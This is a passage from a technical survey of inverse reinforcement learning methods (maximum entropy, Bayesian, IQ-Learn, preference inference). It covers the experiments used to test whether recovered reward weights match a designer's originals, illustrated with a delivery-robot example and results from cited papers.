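They applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records, a map with more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features such as road type and left turns. Trips to different destinations were separate decision problems that shared one set of weights. Having different destinations helps for the same reason that observing the delivery robot on several maps does. On new trips, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for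 a model that picks the fastest route. These figures don't measure how accurate the weights are.

The two sweeps are impossible when a robot's joints can take a continuous range of positions. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sweeps with sampling. The method trains an agent on the current weights, records some of its trajectories, and uses their average feature totals in place of E_θ[f]. The forward problem is then a full deep reinforcement learning task.

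The method also works when the observer does not know which features the reward contains. It starts with a long list of first-, second- and third-order terms in the state variables and estimates the probability of each recorded trajectory from the recorded states alone. It then keeps the features whose totals over a trajectory best predict the logarithm of that probability. This leaves between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 parameters in the neural-network rewards of rival methods. The selection uses the maximum entropy assumption that more probable trajectories have higher rewards. However, a trajectory can also be common because of the robot's mechanics, so a feature could enter the reward for a reason unrelated to the designer.

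### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. They start with a prior P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward is before anyone observes the agent. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions under each reward. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)). Here Q* is the action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and α is the inverse of the temperature. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives the posterior:

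P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) · ∏ᵢ [exp(αQ*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(sᵢ,b))]

Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator as part of an overall constant, but it depends on R. Leaving it out would favour rewards that are high everywhere, even though adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any decision in the endless tasks they consider.

The robot example shows why a range of answers is more informative than a single one. Suppose the observer knows that the step penalty and α are both 1, considers all puddle penalties from 0 to 20 equally plausible, and sees 100 detours in 100 trips. The posterior mean is 12.0, close to the true value of 10, but the central 90% of the posterior runs from 4.8 to 19.2. The data rule out little besides low penalties, and the mean is close to 10 only because of the range the observer chose. With a uniform prior from 0 to 100, the same observations would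 give a mean of 52.

Several different rewards can also explain the same policy. Ramachandran and Amir describe an agent whose preferred action leads to one of three states, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the preference. Because the most probable single reward is then a poor summary, they recommend the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error. They also show that training a new agent on the mean reward gives the lowest expected loss, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. In the three-state example, though, the mean would put some reward on all three states, and this may be further from the reward the designer wrote than any of the separate explanations.

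The prior can encode knowledge about how people write rewards. A Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, suits tasks in which most states carry almost no reward. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir use a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm, applied to a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The way that older method chooses between rewards therefore amounts to an assumption about which rewards designers tend to write.

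The posterior mean has no simple formula, so a sampling program called PolicyWalk estimates it. The program stores a current reward and its optimal policy, and repeatedly proposes a small change to the reward. If the stored policy is not optimal for the new reward, a few steps of policy iteration are usually enough to update it. The program then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with probabilities chosen so that it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

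Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk needs only about N² steps for N states if the prior is uniform and the rewards shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But at a fixed α, small rewards make the agent's choices nearly random, so each observation carries little information, and rescaling later does not restore it. The proof is therefore little guide to how many steps PolicyWalk needs when the data are highly informative.

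The model fits trained agents fairly well, and Ramachandran and Amir give a policy learned by reinforcement learning as an example. The model assumes that the policy doesn't change and the agent isn't exploring, so anyone collecting data should freeze the agent and switch off the random moves it makes during training.

Ziebart and colleagues object to this likelihood because it compares actions one at a time. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B. One branches off immediately, and the other two share a first stretch before they separate. The action-by-action model gives the first path a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each path a third. For a trained agent, the better model can be identified from the training code. The maximum entropy model fits an agent trained with the entropy bonus, if training succeeds, and the action-by-action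 model fits an agent trained without the bonus whose developer later adds randomness based on its Q-values.

### Reading the reward from a Q-function

Bajgar, Abate, Gatsis and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary Bayesian methods must solve the forward problem at every step to calculate Q-values from a reward. Calculating a reward from Q-values takes much less computation, so they sample Q-values and derive the reward from them.

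Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the same shortcut to find a single reward. Their method learns a soft Q-function, which gives the value of each action including future entropy bonuses. With the temperature at 1, this one function determines everything else:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The usual approach alternates between improving the reward and retraining the policy. Here the best policy for any Q is available from the formula, so only Q remains to be learned. In its most common form, the method looks for the Q that maximises

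E[r − r²/(4c)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The first average is over the original policy's recorded transitions, and the second is over starting states. The formula favours high rewards for what the agent did and a low value at the start, so the alternatives it passed up should score lower. The squared term keeps the rewards from growing without limit, and the constant c controls how strongly it does this.

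The squared term also determines which of the rewards that fit the policy is recovered. Combining the three equations gives r = log π + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which is Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula with V as the free function. The robot's detour rate of 73.1% gives log-probabilities of −0.31 for the detour and −1.31 for the direct route. Setting V at the start to −6.69 gives totals of −7 and −8, which are correct for a puddle penalty of 2. Setting it to 0 leaves −0.31 and −1.31. Both versions produce the same behaviour, but a penalty on squared rewards favours small numbers, regardless of the rewards the designer wrote. Garg and colleagues also offer other restrictions, such as capping the reward or requiring it to change smoothly.

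Garg and colleagues prove that the objective has a unique best solution when Q can be any function. The method can work from recorded transitions alone or collect new ones from the environment, and it adds fewer than 15 lines of code to standard reinforcement learning programs. When actions are continuous, the sum in V becomes an integral that is too hard to compute, so the method needs a separate policy network and alternates between updating Q and updating the policy. They also warn that the recovered reward depends on the environment's dynamics, so it may not work in an environment with different dynamics.

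Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the alternation for continuous actions as well. They first train a diffusion policy on the recorded behaviour. This is a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. The corrections show in which direction an action would become more probable, and for an entropy-regularised agent this is, up to a known factor and a known correction, the direction in which Q rises. The method then goes through three stages, each of which runs once:

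1. It trains a Q-network whose slope matches the diffusion policy's corrections and which rates recorded actions above slightly altered ones. It then fits V to this Q.
2. It adds an offset b(s) to Q and V in every state, and fits V again.
3. It trains a reward network on Q − γV(s′).

Stage 2 is necessary because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the slope shows how Q changes between actions but does not identify its offset, which is how high Q is in each state. They choose the offset so that the squared rewards along recorded transitions are small and Q is zero wherever the task has ended. The zero follows from the task, but the preference for small rewards is a convention, much like the one in IQ-Learn. A designer who set a penalty of 1 for every step may not have followed it.

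The method took 0.4 to 1.9 hours on six simulated maze and manipulation tasks, including the time to train the diffusion policy. This was 41% to 69% less than the fastest competing method on each task. IQ-Learn took 6.9 to 14.9 hours in the same comparison, even though it avoids the forward problem in theory. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps, so these times do not measure how long each would take to reach the same accuracy.

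The method trains without running the environment, but it needs a stored dataset from a simple reference policy, such as one that acts at random. It also needs many recorded actions from the original policy, since the first stage works poorly where they are sparse. Computing the slopes requires continuous actions, so the method as described would not apply to a robot that only chooses between two routes.

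Neither IQ-Learn nor the loop-free method returns weights in its standard form. Someone who knows the features can fit a weighted sum of them to the recovered reward, but the fit will be misleading if that reward also contains shaping terms that the designer never wrote.

### Learning the map from behaviour to weights

The remaining approach, dynamic weight-based preference inference, generates its own training examples with known weights. In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) train one agent that receives the weights as an extra input, so that it learns to behave well under many sets of weights. They then run the agent with each set and record the total it collects of each feature. A small neural network with three hidden layers learns to predict the weights from these totals. To analyse a new policy, they average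 its feature totals over several runs and give them to the network, which predicts the weights in under a second.

The observer needs the environment, the list of features, and a plausible range of weights. The method does not search for a reward that explains the policy under study. When several sets of weights fit the policy, training to minimise squared error moves the network's output towards the average of all training weights that led to the same behaviour.

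The effect is visible in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine chooses among ten treasures and the larger ones take longer to reach. The largest treasure is the best choice for any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1, and the network outputs 0.75. The second-largest is best from 0.34 to 0.50, and the network outputs 0.42. Both outputs are close to posterior means under a uniform prior. A network trained this way on the delivery robot, with puddle penalties from 0 to 20, should output about 10.75 for any robot that always takes the detour. With penalties up to 100, it should output about 51.

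In their 2024 journal version, Lu and colleagues base a proof of correctness on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. But the theorem assumes there is a function to approximate. In Deep Sea Treasure, a range of weights leads to each of the ten behaviours, so no function can recover the exact weight from the behaviour. Lu and colleagues accept this and count an answer as correct if it leads to the same policy as the true weights.

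The examples can include the kinds of mistakes that imperfect training produces, which is an advantage when studying trained agents. In the 2023 version, Lu and colleagues added one or two unnecessary steps to 75% of the examples. In the 2024 version, half of the examples come from an agent that sometimes takes its second- or third-best action. The network learns what slightly flawed behaviour looks like under each set of weights. The examples help less if the policy under study has different flaws, perhaps because its developer used another training algorithm.

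Most of the computing time is spent on training, before the method recovers any weights. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 contains 101 settings for two weights that add up to 1, but about 4.6 million for five. Lu and colleagues use a separate table of Q-values for each setting in the small task, and a single network that takes randomly drawn weights as input in the larger ones. Their method took 16% to 77% less total time in the 2023 version, and 50% to 95% less in the 2024 version, than two older methods that train a new agent for every guess at the weights. The advantage grows with each additional policy examined from the same environment, because the network needs no further training.

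### Inputs, costs and outputs

| Method | Input | Main cost | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin and projection | Feature expectations, a simulator | A training run on every pass | A list of policies, with weights from each pass |
| Maximum entropy | Feature expectations, transition probabilities or a simulator | The forward problem at every gradient step | One set of weights and a random policy |
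| Bayesian inference (PolicyWalk) | States and actions, transition probabilities, a prior, α | Updating the optimal policy for the sampled rewards | A distribution over rewards |
| IQ-Learn | Recorded transitions, optionally a simulator | One training run for Q | A Q-function that gives the reward and the policy |
| Loop-free method | Recorded transitions from the original policy and a reference policy | Training a diffusion policy and several networks in sequence | A reward network |
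| Dynamic weight-based preference inference | Feature totals, a simulator, a range of weights | Training one agent across many weights | One set of weights, in under a second per policy |

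## Experiments that compare recovered weights with the originals

Studies all use much the same procedure to test whether a method recovers a designer's weights. The experimenter chooses the weights, trains an agent on them, gives the inverse method the agent's behaviour but not the weights, and compares the estimate with the original. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) replaces the human demonstrator with a planner that maximises the reward for the chosen weights. Agents that learned by trial and error are a harder test because they may fall short of the best behaviour for their weights.

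### Measures of distance

The scale of the weights does not affect the best policy, so researchers remove it before comparing the two sets, for example by dividing each weight by its set's total. The delivery robot's original weights of −1 per step and −10 per puddle become 0.09 and 0.91. Recovered weights of −1 and −2 would become 0.33 and 0.67. Each would then be off by 0.24, for a mean squared error of 0.059.

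The size of this error is a poor predictor of behaviour. On the robot's first map, the best route changes at a puddle penalty of 1.5. An estimate of 1.4 for a true penalty of 1.6 changes the shares by only 0.03 but sends the robot down the wrong route. An estimate of 2 for a true penalty of 10 is much further off but gives the right route. Lu and colleagues raise this problem in the 2024 version of their work and suggest comparing the total rewards that the two sets of weights lead to. This avoids the problem but measures behaviour instead of the weights.

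Cosine similarity compares the directions of two weight vectors and ignores their lengths. The 2019 study uses it, averaged over all the weights that its method still considers possible, and treats a value of 1 as perfect recovery. For the robot,

cosine = (1 × 1 + 10 × 2) / (√101 × √5) ≈ 0.93

Rewards with weights of (−1, −10) and (−1, −2) for steps and puddles have a cosine similarity of 0.93. That looks like a near match, but the two rewards lead to different routes on the map where avoiding a puddle takes 8 extra steps. The cosine also depends on the units. If the designer had counted distance in hundreds of steps, the weights would be (−100, −10) and (−100, −2) and the cosine would be 0.997, although a robot following either reward would behave as before.

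For rewards without comparable weights, researchers can correlate scores instead, but a plain correlation penalises harmless differences such as potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to deal with this. EPIC first converts each reward r into a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes as

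C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If r is a pure shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms cancel to zero, so shaping drops out of any reward that contains it. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that scale, constant shifts and shaping do not affect this distance, so two rewards with different numbers can have a distance of zero.

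In the 2020 experiments, EPIC correctly gave a distance of zero to equivalent rewards that two other measures rated as dissimilar. The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments. However, the formula draws states independently, so it includes moves that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates a learned reward outside the data it was fitted to, where the reward's scores may be inaccurate.

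In the robot example, EPIC can also give a distance of zero between the rewards with w = 2 and w = 10, although they lead to different behaviour when a detour takes 8 extra steps. Until the robot arrives, each move earns −1, or −1 − w if it enters a puddle. On these moves, the first reward is exactly 0.2 times the second, minus 0.8, so the distance is zero if the comparison covers only these moves. The constant shift affects behaviour here because the trips end on arrival. The distance becomes positive if the sampled states also include the finished state, in which the robot waits with a reward of 0.

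*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances of this kind. Each one removes harmless differences, divides the reward by its size and measures the remaining difference. These distances give upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, the most value an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limits apply only to the environment whose transitions were used in the calculation, so a small distance on the robot's first map doesn't guarantee low regret on the second.

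### Preference inference on three tasks

In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested dynamic weight-based preference inference against two baselines, the projection method and a multiplicative-weights method. Dynamic weight-based preference inference uses a network to predict weights from an agent's feature totals. The multiplicative-weights method raises or lowers each weight by a factor that depends on the gap between the two agents' totals for that feature.

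In Deep Sea Treasure, an estimate counted as correct if it fell within the range of weights that leads to the observed treasure. The network was correct for all ten treasures, whether the submarine behaved optimally or took one or two unnecessary steps. The projection method was correct for eight treasures with optimal behaviour and nine with the unnecessary steps. The multiplicative-weights method was correct for nine with optimal behaviour and, by the paper's count, eight with the unnecessary steps, although three of its ten listed estimates lie outside their ranges. This scoring is much stricter for some treasures than for others, since the range is 0.06 to 0.07 for the second-smallest treasure and 0.51 to 1 for the largest.

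In the Traffic task, an agent collects two items, and its reward has five weights that add up to 1, for the number of steps, the items, walking on the road, collisions with cars and bumping into walls. For the Always Safe style, the original weights were 0.01, 0.45, 0.09, 0.44 and 0.01, and the network returned 0.04, 0.45, 0.04, 0.44 and 0.03. With optimal behaviour, no weight was off by more than 0.05 in any of the four styles.

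Averaged over the four styles, the network's mean squared error was 97.7% lower than the projection method's and 99.8% lower than the multiplicative-weights method's. The second comparison isn't very informative, because the multiplicative-weights method put at least 99% of the weight on steps in every style. Step totals are much larger than the other totals, so they probably dominated its updates.

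The error can also be small even when the trade-offs change a lot. The original Always Safe weights penalize a step on the road about 9 times as much as each time step, while the recovered weights penalize the two equally. The mean squared error for this style is still below 0.001 because both weights are small.

The behaviour improved less than the weights did. Lu and colleagues ran an agent with the inferred weights and with the true ones, then compared the total rewards. On this measure, the network's error was only 60.6% lower than the projection method's, which suggests that the projection method's behaviour was less wrong than its weights.

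In Item Gathering, an agent collects coloured items alongside another agent that wants only red ones. The six weights cover steps, walls, green, red and yellow items, and the other agent's success. The network recovered the Competitive style almost exactly but did badly on the Cooperative one:

| | Steps | Walls | Green | Red | Yellow | Other agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
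| Recovered weights | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The original agent valued a red item twice as much as a green one, but under the recovered weights it is worth only a quarter as much. The network produced almost the same weights for Fair and Generous, the other two styles in which the agent values the other's success, so it seems to have learned an average for all three. The Generous result is hard to judge because the paper gives the original weight on red items as 0 where it describes the style and as 0.11 in the results. Over all four styles, the network's mean squared error was still 85.9% lower than the projection method's.

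The test agents came from the same trained model that produced the network's training examples, so the results do not show how well the network would do on a policy from a different training algorithm.

In the 2024 version, half of the observed behaviour was suboptimal. Lu and colleagues again report 100% accuracy in Deep Sea Treasure, 20% above the projection method and 42% above the multiplicative-weights method. On Traffic, the network's error was 94.9% lower than the projection method's and 98.1% lower than the multiplicative-weights method's. On Item Gathering, it was about 75% lower than both. But the error for these two tasks is the squared difference in total reward, which does not measure how accurate the weights were.

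### Matching routes, different weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report weights and behaviour side by side. One of their two environments, Roadworld, is a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai. Simulated drivers choose routes according to three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (lower on faster roads) and efficiency (short travel time). They created ten drivers with different weights, and each driver always took the best route for its weights. They recovered the weights with a maximum entropy method from each driver's complete policy, so there was no sampling error.

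In every run, the policy for the recovered weights visited each road as often as the original policy did, so it chose the same routes except where two were equally good. The recovered weights were close to the originals for six drivers, but the researchers name four clear mismatches. The table lists weights and average scores in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| Original weights | Recovered weights | Scores with original weights | Scores with recovered weights |
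| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.798, −8.991, −4.819 | −6.795, −8.858, −4.817 |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | −6.978, −8.340, −5.047 | −6.970, −8.215, −5.041 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | −6.766, −9.061, −4.813 | −6.754, −8.968, −4.798 |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | −6.556, −10.08, −4.726 | −6.553, −9.945, −4.722 |

The scores differ slightly because the researchers drew random starting points for the 1,000 sample trips and because some routes tie. The differences in the weights are more serious. The first driver gave sustainability no weight, yet the recovered weights give it about 15% of the total. The cosine similarity between that driver's original and recovered weights is 0.93, the same as in the robot example.

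Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the correlation between the values. Roads with faster traffic tend to have both lower fuel use and shorter travel times, so a weight on one value can make up for a missing weight on the other. The table fits this explanation. In the second row, the recovered weight is 0.127 higher than the original for sustainability and 0.152 lower for efficiency. In the third, it is 0.129 lower for sustainability and 0.141 higher for efficiency. The method recovers the combined weight of the two values much better than the split between them.

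One of the original drivers had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.67 on efficiency and 0.33 on the third value, while another had 0.33 on each. None of the two drivers' average scores differ by more than 0.002, so their routes contain very little evidence about the split between sustainability and efficiency, whatever the method of analysis. The recovered weights are averages over ten runs, so the table doesn't show how much the individual runs disagreed.

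The researchers also used both sets of weights to rank 1,000 pairs of random routes. The rankings agreed on 95.0% to 99.8% of the pairs, with the lowest agreement for the driver in the first row of the table. Poor routes can therefore reveal errors in the weights that don't show up in the best routes. Anyone with the original reward can run this check without training another agent.

In the second environment, a simulated firefighter balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at high personal risk). For six agents with different weights, the same method recovered weights that matched the originals to three decimal places. When the researchers first had to learn the two reward components from comparisons between trajectories, no recovered weight was off by more than 0.002.

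The firefighters choose randomly, with better actions more likely, whereas the drivers always take the best route. The extra information in random choices probably explains much of the gap. But the firefighter task also has only two values, and its agents choose exactly as the recovery method assumes. An agent trained by an ordinary algorithm would fit that assumption less closely.

### Correlations over whole episodes

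Garg and colleagues tested the rewards recovered by IQ-Learn on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. Across episodes, the total recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the total true reward. The correlation was 0.90 for GAIL, which trains a network to tell the agent's behaviour from the original's, and 0.72 for SQIL, which gives recorded actions a reward of 1 and the agent's own actions a reward of 0. SQIL's reward is fixed in advance, so a correlation of 0.72 is possible without inferring what the designer rewarded.

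A correlation over whole episodes is a weak test because episodes differ in length and overall quality, and many different rewards reflect those differences. Suppose the delivery robot makes trips of 10, 40, 80 and 120 steps and drives through 1, 3, 9 and 11 puddles. Its total penalties under the original weights are 20, 70, 170 and 230. These totals have a correlation of 0.995 with the number of steps, so a recovered reward that ignored puddles would almost match IQ-Learn's result. Hopper has a similar problem because an episode ends when the robot falls, so good episodes last longer. Comparing the rewards of individual steps, or of different routes for the same trip, would be a stricter test.

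In other tasks, the correlation between IQ-Learn's implicit reward and the true reward was 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, 0.92 for landing a spacecraft, 0.86 for a running robot called Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong. An agent can copy a policy well even when its implicit reward agrees only moderately with the true one. In Pong, the IQ-Learn agent scored 19 points, compared with the original's 21, and in Half-Cheetah its total reward was within 1% of the original's.

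### Designs that make weights easier to recover

Roadworld shows how correlated features affect weight recovery, and the largest treasure in Deep Sea Treasure shows the effect of a weight that can vary widely without changing any choice. The evidence on poorly trained agents is less consistent. Adding unnecessary steps in Deep Sea Treasure raised the multiplicative-weights method's misses from one to three but lowered the projection method's from two to one. The preference-inference network was unaffected, probably because its training examples contained the same kind of mistake.

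Varied environments help recover weights when features are correlated or when changing a weight doesn't change the policy in one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an environment can reveal by how strongly its best policy responds to a small change in the reward. The stronger the response, the fewer trajectories the observer needs. If the policy doesn't respond to a particular change, no number of trajectories from that environment will reveal it.

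The robot's true puddle penalty is 10, and its temperature is known to be 1. On the first map, where the robot almost never takes the direct route, estimating the penalty with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 600 million trips. On the map where avoiding one puddle takes 8 extra steps, the robot goes around it on 88% of its trips, and the same precision would take about 950 trips.

Villin and colleagues turn this into a method for choosing environments. It cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information where the estimate is still uncertain. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. They judge a reward by the performance it leads to, so the result shows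 that the recovered weights are useful but doesn't establish that they equal the originals. Applying the method to a trained policy usually requires another training run for each new environment.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test on a grid-world agent with two reward features whose weights drifted randomly over time. The researchers recovered the features and weights together, then used the recovered reward in two changed worlds, Blocked Gridworld and Sticky Gridworld. The resulting policies were close to optimal in both and better than those of the competing methods. Before comparing the weights, however, the researchers aligned the recovered features with the true ones, which is possible only when the true features are known.

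An experimenter can also make the agent choose more randomly by raising its temperature, but this helps only up to a point. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that at a high temperature the agent visits more states, but its choices depend less on the reward. On the robot's first map, the number of trips needed falls from 600 million at temperature 1 to about 16,000 at temperature 7, then rises to about a million at temperature 100 because the robot chooses almost at random. These figures assume that the observer knows the temperature.

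Tran and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off by pooling several agents that have different rewards but share an environment. They assume that a few common patterns, mixed in different proportions, can describe all the agents' policies. An agent then doesn't need to visit every state, as long as other agents do and their behaviour covers all the patterns. In experiments in three domains, this gave better estimates of rewards in states that an agent had not visited. With 128 agents, it was also up to 13 times faster than analysing each one separately. Pooling does not remove the ambiguity from shaping, since all the agents face the same environment, so the method also assumes that the average reward over the actions in each state is known. This assumption works much like the economists' anchor action.

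Pooling trajectories is harder when nobody has recorded which agent produced each one. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mixed 20 trajectories from two agents in a small grid world. One agent preferred grass and the other rocks. Their method sorted the trajectories into two groups and recovered each agent's favourite terrain and the terrains it avoided. They plot the weights but do not report the numerical error.

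In 50 repetitions, a model with one set of weights fitted the mixed data almost as well as a model with two, with average log-likelihoods per trajectory of −203.73 and −203.70 respectively. The method also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither agent had gone there.

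## Experiments that retrain an agent on the recovered reward

The round-trip test only requires the recovered reward to give a number for each step, so it works whether the reward is a neural network or a weighted sum. It measures whether the recovered reward can replace the original one in training, which is often what people want to know.

### The test and its control

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, provide most of a sound protocol. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories rather than by inverse reinforcement learning, but the test works the same way:

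1. Freeze the recovered reward.
2. Start a new agent from the same kind of starting point as the original, usually a random network. It must not inherit anything from an agent that the inverse method trained along the way.
3. Train it with the original's algorithm and settings.
4. Repeat this with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial network and the random choices during training.
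5. Score each new agent on the ground-truth reward, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

The behaviour comparison is an addition to their protocol, and it is useful because agents can earn the same score in different ways. With a puddle penalty of 10, the delivery robot's direct route has a total penalty of 24, and so does a dry route of 24 steps. Only the step and puddle counts show which route a robot took.

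In their main experiment, McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each reward. This helps separate chance variation in reward learning from chance variation in agent training. If all five agents fail on one reward, that reward is probably bad, but if only one fails, it may just have had an unlucky training run.

The test also needs a control group of agents trained afresh on the original reward, because these differ from one another too. Suppose that on a large map, five such robots end up with average penalties of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, and five robots trained on the recovered reward end up with 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26. The averages differ by 2, with a standard error of 1, so the recovered reward is probably slightly worse, but five runs of each are not enough to be sure. An experimenter with only one original robot would measure an average loss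 between 0 and 4, depending on which of the five it was. Differences in behaviour among agents trained on the original reward likewise show how much difference to expect from training alone.

When a retrained agent does badly, the recovered reward may be wrong or the training may have failed to maximise it. Scoring both the original and the retrained policy on the recovered reward often shows which. Suppose the second robot drives through the puddles. If the recovered puddle penalty is 1, its route has a total penalty of 6, compared with 7 for the detour, so training worked and the recovered reward is wrong. If the recovered puddle penalty is 2, the route through the puddles totals 8 and the detour is still 7, so training failed to find the best policy.

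Experimenters can make the test more demanding by changing the environment or the learning algorithm:

| Version | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same environment | The reward is good enough to reproduce the behaviour there | The reward is wrong in situations that beginners get into, or training got stuck |
| Changed dynamics or layout | The reward still leads to the goal when the way to reach it changes | The reward depends on the old environment, or the new task is harder to learn |
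| Different learning algorithm | The reward does not rely on the peculiarities of one algorithm | The new algorithm exploits an error that the old one missed, or it maximises a slightly different objective |

Retraining an agent in the same environment is the weakest test, because even a reward that merely restates the original policy can pass. Retraining in a different environment exposes such rewards, but a pass is evidence only for the change that the experimenter tried. The original policy is no longer a fair comparison in the new environment, so the control has to be an agent trained there on the true reward. Retraining with a different algorithm is a separate test, which experimenters can combine with a change of environment.

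### Retraining in the same environment

Abbeel and Ng ran an early, related test on 128-by-128 grids. They divided each grid into 64 blocks and gave each block a hidden weight, which was the reward for standing in it. Each weight had a 90% chance of being zero, so a typical grid had about six rewarding blocks. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and went in a random direction.

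Abbeel and Ng measured performance as a fraction of the original policy's value, averaged over 20 grids. Their method came close to the original with only a few observed trajectories, and needed far fewer than methods that copied actions. One of those methods repeated the original policy's action in squares where it had been observed and moved at random elsewhere. Two others used a single rule for each block of squares and never reached the original's performance, because their policies were too simple. When Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks had non-zero weights, their method needed even fewer trajectories.

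An exact solver computed the policies, so failed training runs could not have affected these results. However, the loop returns a set of policies and the score is for the best one, so this is not a test of one frozen reward. The experiment also did not measure how close the 64 recovered weights came to the hidden ones.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows that successful retraining in the original environment can be weak evidence that a learned reward is correct. The researchers fitted networks directly to the true reward's values on transitions from a trained agent, which is easier than inferring a reward from behaviour. In two grid worlds, agents trained on the true reward and on a learned one had almost identical returns, although the two rewards gave substantially different outputs. The researchers describe how the environment could be changed so that an agent following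 the learned reward would earn nothing under the true one.

Modern methods can fail even this weak version of the test. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and recorded 100 trajectories from each original policy. They recovered a reward from these trajectories with a method based on GAIL, then trained new agents on it in the same environment. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the new agents ended up with a negative true return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving before they performed well.

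### Why a reward can work during joint training and fail afterwards

GAIL and related methods alternate between training a network to distinguish the agent from the original and training the agent to behave more like the original. The reward only has to correct the mistakes the agent is currently making. Once the delivery robot has learned to avoid puddles, for example, the reward can lose its puddle penalty without immediately affecting the robot's score. A new robot trained on that final reward would drive through the puddles.

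Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the agent matches the original perfectly, GAIL's network outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A reward based on that output is the same everywhere, so it gives a new agent no guidance.

Sapora and colleagues explain that older methods avoid this problem because they solve the forward problem for each candidate reward, which already amounts to retraining but takes a lot of computing time. Newer methods make only a small improvement to the agent before they change the reward again. This is much faster, but no agent ever has to learn the whole task from the final reward.

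The data can also become one-sided. McKinney and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah by varying how long the agent trained between rounds of data collection, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more training, the agent that learned alongside the reward did better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward did worse. In the 8-million-step run they examined, most comparisons involved high-scoring movement, while a 1-million-step run covered a wider range. They suspect this made the reward unreliable for the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

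The mechanism is clearer in a smaller experiment on a 20-by-20 grid, where two rooms were joined by a narrow gap and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The agent that learned alongside the reward network seldom visited the outer room, so there was little data about it, and the network sometimes gave squares there falsely high values. Some new agents trained on the recovered reward did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

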